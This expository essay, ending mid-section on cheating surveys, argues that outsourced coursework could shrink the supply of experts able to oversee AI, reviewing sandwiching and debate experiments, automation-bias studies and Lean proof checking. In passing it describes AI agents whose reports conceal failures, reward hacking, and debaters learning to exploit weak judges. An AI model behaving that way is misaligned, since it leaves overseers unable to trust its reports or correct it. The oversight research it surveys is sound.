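# Outsourced coursework and the supply of human experts who can oversee AI

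## Contract cheating, AI oversight and the argument that connects them

In contract cheating, a student submits a third party's work for academic credit. The third party may be a paid essay writer, a freelance programmer or a relative. Universities have mostly treated it as a problem of honesty and fair marking. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, students have also been able to get much of the same work from an AI system in seconds, at almost no cost.

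AI oversight is the work of checking, correcting and approving what AI systems do. Many proposed methods rely on experts in the relevant field, such as a radiologist who can see that an automated reading of a scan is wrong or a programmer who can see that a piece of code will fail. Most of these experts are trained at universities. If students outsource much of their coursework, fewer graduates may be able to do this checking, just as the amount of AI work to check increases. Whether this happens depends on a chain of claims, any of which could be wrong.

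### What counts as contract cheating

The term "contract cheating" dates from *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism?* (Clarke and Lancaster, 2006), which defined it as handing in, for academic credit, work that the student had paid a contractor to write. The paper reported on RentACoder, a website where customers posted programming jobs and coders bid to do them. Most of the jobs were legitimate, but some were university assignments. Clarke and Lancaster called contract cheating plagiarism's successor because the usual defence, plagiarism software, does not catch it. The software looks for text that two documents share. *Assessing Contract Cheating Through Auction Sites* (Lancaster and Clarke, 2007) pointed out that a bought program is new, so the software has nothing to match.

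Later definitions dropped the requirement of payment. In *What is contract cheating?*, Australia's higher-education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), defines the term to include assignments done for free by relatives or friends, unauthorised use of file-sharing sites, and exams sat by stand-ins.

Suppose a first-year computing student has to write a program that sorts a list of names. If she copies a classmate's program and hands it in as her own, that is plagiarism. The work already existed, and software that compares submissions has a fair chance of matching the two programs. If she posts the assignment on an auction site and pays a stranger to write a new program, that is contract cheating in the 2006 sense. If her brother writes it for nothing, that is contract cheating under TEQSA's definition but not under the 2006 one. If she writes the program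 herself and a tutor at the university's help desk explains why her loop never ends, that is permitted help, because she still did the part that the assignment was meant to make her do.

Now suppose she pastes the assignment into a chatbot and hands in what comes back. This is AI outsourcing, which means having an AI system do assessed work that the student should have done herself. It may or may not break the rules. One lecturer bans it, another allows AI "for support" without explaining where support ends, and a third has written no rule. A disciplinary committee would decide her case on those differences, but they hardly affect how well she understands sorting, because she skipped the same practice each time.

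### Why capable systems are hard to supervise

Scalable oversight refers to both a research problem and the methods that address it. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The methods aim to let people supervise work they could not fully judge unaided. For example, a supervisor might consult an AI assistant, or listen to a debate between two AI systems arguing opposite sides, before deciding.

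Older automated systems typically produced a single prediction or risk score, and oversight meant finding out whether it was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how oversight has become much more complicated. A long report or a large piece of code often has no single right answer to check it against. AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, produce plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and their reports on their own work sometimes conceal failures. Readers also take fluent prose or many citations as a sign of accuracy.

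Checking some work, such as a finished sudoku, is much easier than doing it. A good deal of professional work is harder to check because the fault is something missing, such as a precedent a lawyer should have cited or a diagnosis a doctor should have considered, and only someone who would have thought of it notices the gap. MIT Horizon's *Learning and performance in the world of generative AI* gives the example of an essay on sorghum and the economy. Anyone can see that the AI has produced an essay, but it takes some knowledge of the subject to tell whether it is any good.

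People judge a model's work at several stages. During training, developers ask people to rate the model's outputs, then adjust it towards what the raters prefer. Raters who cannot tell correct answers from plausible ones reward plausible answers even when they are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop for agents in use: if tired users approve plans they have barely read, and developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, training favours plans that are easy to approve without careful reading.

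Experts also write answers that researchers use to train AI systems or grade them. Anthropic's 2022 experimental design uses tasks at which specialists succeed and unaided non-experts fail, so that researchers can check the answers of non-experts working with an AI against those of the specialists. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups.

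Experts also approve the work of AI systems already in use. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that searches head scans for bleeding. A radiologist reviews what the tool has flagged and overrides its mistakes, while a senior radiologist audits the decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues stress that an overseer, meaning anyone who judges, corrects or approves an AI system's work, needs both the power to step in and the ability to recognise when to do so. An overseer with only the power gives an organisation what they call an "illusion of control".

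### Doing a task and learning from it

Psychologists distinguish performance from learning. Performance is what an observer can measure while someone practises. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or skill, which shows up in what the person later retains or can transfer to new problems. One occurs without the other often enough that good performance in training is an unreliable guide to learning. Under a test from Schmidt and Bjork (1992), a difference between two ways of practising counts as a difference in learning if it lasts, or if it remains after the condition that produced it is removed.

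The same test applies to AI. Suppose a student's essays rise by a full grade when she uses a chatbot. If she then loses access to it and her grade on another essay a month later is back where it began, only her assisted performance improved. An essay written at home may show only assisted performance, though employers and the public tend to read a degree as evidence of what a graduate can do unassisted.

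Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, warns against treating a doctor's success with AI as a sign of what the doctor has learned, because the effort a tool removes may be what fixes a skill in memory. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, relay the case of a doctor in the second year of specialist training who struggled to explain the reasoning behind an AI-generated note that was flawless in structure and detail.

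Medical writers have also named several ways AI can undermine people's skills. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) lists three: deskilling, the loss of a skill a person once had; never-skilling, the failure to form a skill because AI did the practice tasks; and mis-skilling, in which a person takes over the AI's errors or bias. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, 2025) uses "upskilling inhibition" for much the same thing as never-skilling.

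Researchers can compare a deskilled doctor with her own earlier record, but a never-skilled trainee has no such record, so they can only compare her with similar trainees who did the practice. The trainee may not realise that anything is missing. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares never-skilling to learning to drive with the autopilot always on, then having to drive unaided for the first time when it switches off. The main worry with outsourced coursework is never-skilling, because most students have not yet acquired the skill.

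### The argument in six premises

The literatures on cheating and AI oversight have mostly developed separately. TEQSA comes close to connecting them when it warns that students who outsource their work will be unable to show employers the expected skills, but it does not extend this warning to AI oversight.

Writers on automation have started from the problem of oversight. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the people monitoring automated systems were former manual operators, relying on skills that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes the passage and applies it to computer security, where senior staff have learned their skills by scanning for weaknesses and reading logs. For Gaube and colleagues, a central dilemma is that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to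 oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may never develop the foundations of expertise, and that oversight itself degrades the overseer.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that a world that hands research tasks entirely to AI would eventually stop producing experts who can evaluate surprising results. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) raises the possibility of a generation that can operate the tools of science but cannot question them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises a similar concern about junior staff, who learn through the narrow, repetitive tasks that companies automate first. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the result the "missing junior loop". Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, use randomized experiments with software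 developers to study how AI help affects the skills that people need to supervise AI.

Nearly all of this research concerns people already at work or in professional training. The argument that students' outsourced essays could lead to a shortage of people able to oversee AI therefore has to draw on work on both contract cheating and AI oversight.

1. Overseeing capable AI systems needs people with domain expertise, that is, enough knowledge and skill in a subject to do and judge its work without AI help.
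2. Students outsource much of their coursework, to people or to AI.
3. Most of this outsourcing goes undetected.
4. Outsourcing prevents the learning that the coursework should have produced.
5. The loss reaches the people who would otherwise have become overseers.
6. Credentials fail to filter out those who did not learn.

The argument's conclusion is that outsourced coursework will shrink the supply of people able to oversee AI. How much it shrinks depends on several shares multiplied together. In an invented example with a hundred students who would have become overseers, if half outsource enough to matter, half of those escape detection, half of those fail to learn the material and half of those never make it up, the loss is about six people. If each share is nine-tenths, the loss is about sixty-six. Real shares would also depend on one another, since a student who outsources everything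 has probably learned less than one who outsourced a single essay. Multiplying averages from unrelated studies would therefore not give a reliable estimate.

Premise 1 would be false if people without subject knowledge, working with AI tools, judged as well as specialists do. It would also be false wherever a machine can do the checking. Anthropic has published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI, Claude, wrote largely on its own over 11 days in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but nobody has to follow the steps to trust them. Few professions have a comparable tool. Some oversight also requires other kinds of knowledge. Gaube and colleagues assign part of it to developers, who watch how a system behaves over many cases, and part to compliance officers.

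A more sweeping objection is that well-aligned systems will need no overseers at all. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Catalini and colleagues reject the related hope that AI can verify AI, because systems with the same blind spots would miss each other's mistakes. But their argument depends on how much the blind spots overlap, and two systems that fail on different cases could check each other rather well.

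Premise 2 depends on the share of their practice that students outsource. A survey that asks whether they have ever outsourced anything doesn't measure this, because a student who buys one essay in three years still does most of the practice in a degree. The premise would fail if outsourcing were rare, or if students outsourced only tasks that taught them little.

Universities would refute premise 3 if they identified most outsourced work without accusing many honest students. The second condition matters because a detector that flagged every submission would also catch all the outsourced ones. The premise applies only to outsourcing that breaks the rules. If a course permits AI, there is nothing to detect, and the argument goes directly from premise 2 to premise 4. Students who are caught also don't learn a skill such as sorting a list unless they then have to do the work themselves.

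Schmidt and Bjork's test could, in principle, settle premise 4. The premise is false if students who outsourced coursework later perform as well unaided as comparable students who did not. This could happen because some students may learn from the answer they bought by studying it as a worked example, and some coursework may have taught very little to begin with. The students must be comparable because, if struggling students outsource more, their results will be worse on average even if outsourcing does no harm. A correlation alone would not show whether outsourcing or their existing difficulties caused the worse results.

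Premise 5 fails if students who outsource heavily rarely enter the occupations that supply overseers, or if they outsource only coursework unrelated to their future work, as when an engineering student buys her one compulsory history essay. It also fails if graduates catch up in their first years of employment, though that depends on employers still giving juniors the tasks they learn from. The number of graduates per post also matters, because a country that trains ten competent graduates for every oversight post can lose one or two of them and still fill the post.

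Premise 6 would be false if degrees, licensing examinations or employers' own tests reliably separated people who can do the work from people who cannot. Their reliability depends heavily on secured assessment, which is done under conditions that give good grounds to believe the work is the student's own. Without it, a credential may lack validity, meaning that the result no longer supports the claim that the graduate can do the work. Reliable screening would turn unnoticed incompetence into a visible shortage of qualified people, which universities and employers could at least try to fill, but it would not restore the missing knowledge.

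## Experiments on whether human judges need subject knowledge

Several research groups have run experiments that bear on premise 1, the claim that overseeing capable AI systems takes domain expertise. The researchers give people without the relevant training hard questions and input from an AI that is often but not always right, then measure how often those people reach the correct answer.

### The sandwiching experiment

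Anthropic's 2022 experiment follows the sandwiching design, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-specialists try to get reliable work from a model that outperforms them but not specialists. They might, for example, cross-examine the model, retrain it or have two copies of it debate, but they are not allowed to ask the specialists for help or read anything the specialists have written. When the non-specialists are satisfied, the specialists grade the result. If it falls short, the researchers change the method and start again.

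Cotra's example is medical advice. People with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound advice, and doctors then judge whether they succeeded. A method that kept passing such tests might also work on systems that outperform every doctor, whose advice no human could grade. Anthropic describes the goal as enough justified confidence that "we will no longer need the experts". Reaching that goal would come close to refuting premise 1.

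The 2022 experiment was a simplified version in which participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the specialists. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other, QuALITY, used questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, too little time to read the story. They answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

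| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than either did alone, about ten points above the model's best score, but well below the estimates for experts. The help also made them overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and when their combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time.

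The results come from very few people. Anthropic hired five for each task and excluded one from each group who had done far better than the others unaided (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading). The exclusion makes sense because the design needs participants who lack the relevant skill, but both excluded people, working alone, outscored the combined vote of the other four in their group, who had the model's help. Anthropic attributed these scores to a talent for trivia in one case and for speed-reading in the other, though it could not fully rule out cheating. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would not happen when overseeing AI in real use.

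### How the assisted participants got their answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts to see where the improvement came from. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly averaged 4.5 turns with the model, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when participants had not consulted it. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

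A hypothetical example shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60. Alone, she gets about 55 right. Now suppose she has a model with a 60% chance of being right on any question, and she accepts all its answers to the 60 she doesn't know. She gets 40 plus 36, or 76, which is close to what Anthropic's participants scored, without catching any of the model's errors on those 60 questions. If the model's accuracy improves to 95%, she gets 97. That is only two points more than the model would score alone, down from 16, and the three remaining errors are all on questions she couldn't answer herself.

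On this reading, the experiment is not evidence against premise 1, because everything the person added came from what she already knew. But the reanalysis is only suggestive, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers whatever strategy people used.

It also doesn't explain the reading task, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success. Nobody could have known the answers to the reading questions beforehand. Anthropic's participants described asking the model for a quotation from the story, or searching the text for a name the model had mentioned. People with no special knowledge could check the model's claims this way because the evidence was in front of them in plain English.

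Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the preliminary one, 192 people recruited online each answered four hard two-option questions after chatting freely with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who had its help did worse, at 69%. A further group also read a short AI-written argument for each option and reached 73%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the model alone.

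The main study gave people better conditions. The researchers paid 106 British freelancers to work through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each one, participants gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

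The model was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. After weeks of paid research, participants finished at 74% without the guiding questions and 73% with them.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants on average became more confident in its answer after researching it, though they moved further towards right answers than towards wrong ones. Their written explanations suggest why. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. That inference is sound only for someone who would have known where to look for contrary evidence and recognised it. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to review the guiding questions for the items GPT-4 had got wrong. The specialists thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the correct answer, and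 participants had no way of telling which ones they were.

The study offers weak evidence in the other direction, since participants who reported medical, legal or constructed-language experience were not significantly more accurate. But the statistical model looked for a benefit across all four fields at once, so it could have missed a benefit from medical experience that helped with medical questions but not with contract law or Lojban. None of the judges were specialists, and Recchia and colleagues say that the bias they saw might not carry over to expert judges or to stronger forms of help.

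Newer models haven't made it easier for lay people to contribute. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, tested whether people and AI together do better than either alone. It compared the judgments of more than 420 lay people with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about specialist knowledge, factual claims, long documents and deception. By majority vote the people were right on 49.9% of questions, and the model was right on 68.9%. A rule that chose between the two according to their confidence reached 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that was too small to distinguish from zero. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items, which limited the possible improvement.

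Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model had been right. When the model had been wrong, which is when an overseer would be most useful, the 5.3-point gain was not statistically significant.

The results were different for conversations that tested whether people could spot deception. The people's majority vote beat the model by one item out of sixty, and the two made different mistakes, with people detecting social manipulation and the model detecting technical threats. Spotting a manipulator depends more on ordinary social experience than on a degree, so premise 1 is probably weaker for this part of oversight.

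A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, covers 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination generally did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding people generally made the results worse when the AI was better. This fits the idea that an overseer has to contribute something the system lacks, though it doesn't establish that this must be subject knowledge.

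### Debate with lay judges

Debate between AIs is the best-developed proposal for doing without expert judges. Each AI can win by pointing out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who couldn't have produced the right answer can still recognise it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Each participant chose the statement that seemed right. In the basic debate condition, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Each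 copy defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one assigned statement, true or false, and answered the participant's questions.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to the confident ones took accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges' confidence was also fairly informative, as those who rated it at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time.

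This is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it can replace expertise. Guessing on a two-option question would score 50% on average. The debate judges started below that, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false general belief about the topic, and finished less than eight points above it. Other participants read a debate and then answered a related question it had not covered. They scored 58.4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

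Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, most of which were weaker models than the debaters. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, falling from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the change just missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had little to gain because their training data probably contained the relevant facts. On these questions, knowing the subject helped more than hearing it debated, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% before reading any arguments and the human judges scored 58% after the debates.

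Earlier experiments had found clearer gains from debate when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. When everyone had the same information, the benefit over simply asking the judge was small or inconsistent. A hidden passage is unusually easy to share with the judge because a debater can quote it, but the knowledge missing from a judge who has never read a head scan is much harder to convey in 300 words.

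Developers could also use debate to produce training labels, the judgments of right and wrong from which a model learns. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without human judges. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers checked these decisions against automated tests and answer keys. They scored the judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

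Letting judges hear a critic as well as the proposer, instead of the proposer alone, raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, and approving a wrong solution is the more harmful kind of mistake in training. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

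In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to report the critic's objection instead of checking it. To check an objection to a program, a judge must be able to trace what the program does with a particular input. So debate made the judge's job easier but still required some programming skill. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to "fuzzier" fields, such as the design of scientific experiments, where no automated test exists and developers still rely heavily on experts' labels.

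Researchers have also begun to train models on the results of debates. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and others in which such training reduced reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. They cite another 2026 study in which debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the weak judge.

### Experts and novices judging the same AI output

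None of these experiments compared specialists with non-specialists on the same AI output, which would be the obvious test of premise 1. A few medical studies come closer to this comparison, but most are small and their novices are usually junior professionals.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the clearest result, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists rated about 80%, 81% and 82% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%.

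The three groups performed about equally well when the advice was good. When it was bad, the less experienced groups did much worse than the most experienced radiologists, who were still wrong more than half the time.

A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern with nine readers. On scans where the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of cases as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only thirty readings, so the figures could easily shift in a larger study. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

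The brain-scan result fits poorly with a simple version of premise 1. Without the AI, the inexperienced readers did as well on those scans as the very experienced ones. They apparently knew enough to reach the right answer but gave it up when the AI disagreed. Experience may have given the other readers the confidence to keep a correct judgment, and it isn't obvious that a degree teaches that, even if students do their own coursework.

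Other comparisons are less favourable to experts. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI's advice was correct, and non-experts were more likely to correct their mistakes with its help. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in bowel disease identified ChatGPT's answers about as rarely as other clinicians did (34% against 31%), though recognising who wrote an answer is different from recognising whether it is right. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI judge's output.

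*Human vs. artificial intelligence* had a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator look for factual errors in the same 70 chatbot answers about medicines. The expert flagged errors in 55.7% of them, the beginner in 45.7% and the advanced evaluator in 32.9%. The beginner should have flagged the fewest if checking improved steadily with knowledge. The three often disagreed, so it is hard to say who was right. All of them preferred the physicians' answers nearly every time, so the beginner was good enough for that cruder judgment.

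Two studies of emotional support compared experts with real lay people. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers agreed poorly with experts on the same conversations (a median of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement) and gave more generous ratings on 18 of 21 measures. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) examined support given by AI systems. Agreement between pairs of experts was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on its three measures, while agreement between pairs of lay raters, on a similar statistic, was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. Experts who agree can still be wrong, since people with the same training can share its mistakes. But a model trained on those lay ratings would be learning largely from noise.

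### Machines as judges and proof checkers

*What Users Cannot See* also reports that two AI judges agreed with the average of the experts at between 0.63 and 0.72, far better than lay raters agreed with one another. Companies could replace the experts with a model if this held generally, but two other studies found exceptions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that a leading model agreed much less with expert consensus until researchers built the experts' reasoning into it, and that rewording the instructions did not close the gap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which drew on 45 scientists, found cases where an AI predicted that specialists would disagree about a criticism of a paper, but they agreed because they shared standards that the AI lacked. In all three studies, the researchers could tell whether the AI was a good judge only by comparing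 it with experts. Checking an AI this way may take far fewer experts than judging everything by hand, but it still requires some good ones.

Proof checkers are a stronger case, because they don't imitate anyone's judgment. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one in which every step has been traced back to the basic rules of logic, normally by a computer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. It governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*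 that it was published without a paper.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, had accepted every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out a fake proof that simply declares the theorem an axiom, which Lean allows.

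The checkers themselves could have been faulty. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how AI models helped to expose a series of bugs in Lean's core and in other checkers during 2026. In response, he built a checker with a proof of its own reliability, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. Machines have replaced the human referee in judging whether the argument is valid, and have done this better than a referee could.

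People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what they meant, which can be harder than it sounds. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has written a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement, but the mistake would come to light because no proof of it could succeed. A misstatement that is true but weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because a machine can prove it and report success. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw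 only "checked in Lean" might have assumed so.

Specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Software then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. *The Twenty Lines*, an anonymous web essay published by Artificial Wasteland, estimates that a person must read about twenty lines. It also says that an early version of the statement failed to exclude one point where the zeta function has no value. Lean assigns a value there anyway, and if that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the gap.

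Checking 20 lines instead of 17 million saves experts an enormous amount of time, but sometimes they have far more to check. Xena describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Experts also have work to do after the check. Certification alone doesn't explain the new ideas in the Riemann proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining them.

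Outside mathematics, such checkers are mainly useful for software, and Lean is also a programming language in which people can write code and prove it correct. The proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and people make mistakes in specifications too. If the specification for sorting a list of names requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Programmers more often rely on automated tests, which catch only the failures someone thought to test for.

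In medicine, law and most of the sciences, nobody has written a formal definition of a correct answer. Some answers are eventually shown to be right or wrong, as when a biopsy contradicts a scan or a court invalidates a contract. But by then someone has usually acted on the AI's answer, so a person who wants to catch the mistake in time has to judge the work itself.

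## Surveys of how much coursework students hand over

The evidence for premise 2, the claim that students outsource much of their coursework, comes mostly from students' own reports. Students have good reason to keep quiet, because universities punish contract cheating severely and many students aren't sure whether their use of AI was cheating. Researchers have tried several ways of getting honest answers, and the way they ask can more than double the reported rate.

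### Paid contract cheating

Newton (2018), in *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education*, pooled 71 samples from 65 studies, with data from 1978 to 2016. Of the 54,514 students, 1,919 (3.52%) said they had paid someone to do an assignment. In samples from 2014 onwards, the figure was 15.7%.

The rise is less certain than those two numbers suggest. Each year's samples came from different universities, often in different countries, and the year of the study explained only about 14% of the variation between samples. Students also reported more cheating of other kinds over the same period, so the change may not be specific to paid work.

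The samples were also poor, and about 70% consisted of whoever volunteered. In the 39 samples for which Newton could find or estimate a response rate, fewer than 6% of the students invited had answered. Researchers did not report promising anonymity in more than half of all the samples. Students who had bought work were probably the least likely to reply, so he thinks the true rate is higher than the surveys suggest. Larger surveys of the same kind would not help, because they would only add more people who are willing to answer.

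*Contract Cheating A Circle of Paid and Unpaid Friends* (2019), an Australian study, reported that about 6% of university students had outsourced coursework, whether paid or unpaid. This is the same order of magnitude as the figure for paid outsourcing alone.

### Rewarding truthful answers

*1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating* (Curtis, 2021) describes another Australian team's survey of 4,098 students at six universities and six independent colleges. Curtis and his colleagues gave money to charity for each completed survey, and told half the students that their chosen charity would receive more if their answers were more truthful.

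The researchers could not check whether a student had bought an essay, so they scored honesty using the Bayesian truth serum, a method developed by the economist Drazen Prelec. Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* explains that the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If students predict that 3% of their classmates will admit to buying an essay, and 6% do, those who said yes score well. The method relies on people's tendency to think that whatever they have done is more common than others suppose. A student who has bought an essay should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than predicted, and so expect a better score for telling the truth. Few students will have worked this out, but the thought of costing a charity money may have been enough to make them answer honestly.

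With the incentive, about two and a half times as many students admitted to submitting work they had paid for. To adjust for students who still kept quiet, the researchers used everyone's guesses of how many students cheat and how many cheaters would admit it. As a simplified example with invented numbers, if 4% admit it and students think half of all cheaters would, the estimate is 8%. The real estimate was also about 8% for buying an assignment, and 11% for submitting a pre-written one downloaded from the internet. Earlier surveys had suggested 2% to 4% for bought work.

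The rise in admissions is more reliable than the 8% estimate, because it comes from comparing two groups who took the same survey. The 8% also depends on students' guesses about one another, and most students can't know how often strangers buy essays.

### Hiding the answer in a list

List randomization, also called a list experiment, protects students by never asking the sensitive question on its own. Researchers randomly divide students into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses for reading", and each student reports only how many are true of them. The other group sees the same four plus "I have used AI to cheat on an assessment". If the first group averages 1.50 and the second 1.59, the extra 0.09 comes from the added statement, because random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike. This means about 9% of the students have cheated with AI. A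 student who answers "2" doesn't reveal whether they cheated, since any two of the statements could be the true ones.

The drawback is noise, because most of the variation in the answers comes from the harmless statements, such as the one about glasses. If the number of harmless statements that are true typically varies by about one from student to student, distinguishing 9% from zero requires roughly a thousand students in each group.

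*How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) used this method in August 2024 with British undergraduates in their second year or above. When asked directly, 8.9% said they had cheated with AI in the previous 12 months. The list experiment gave an estimate of 21.9%, or 26.4% among those who used AI. Because each group had just over 600 students, the 21.9% estimate is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 35%.

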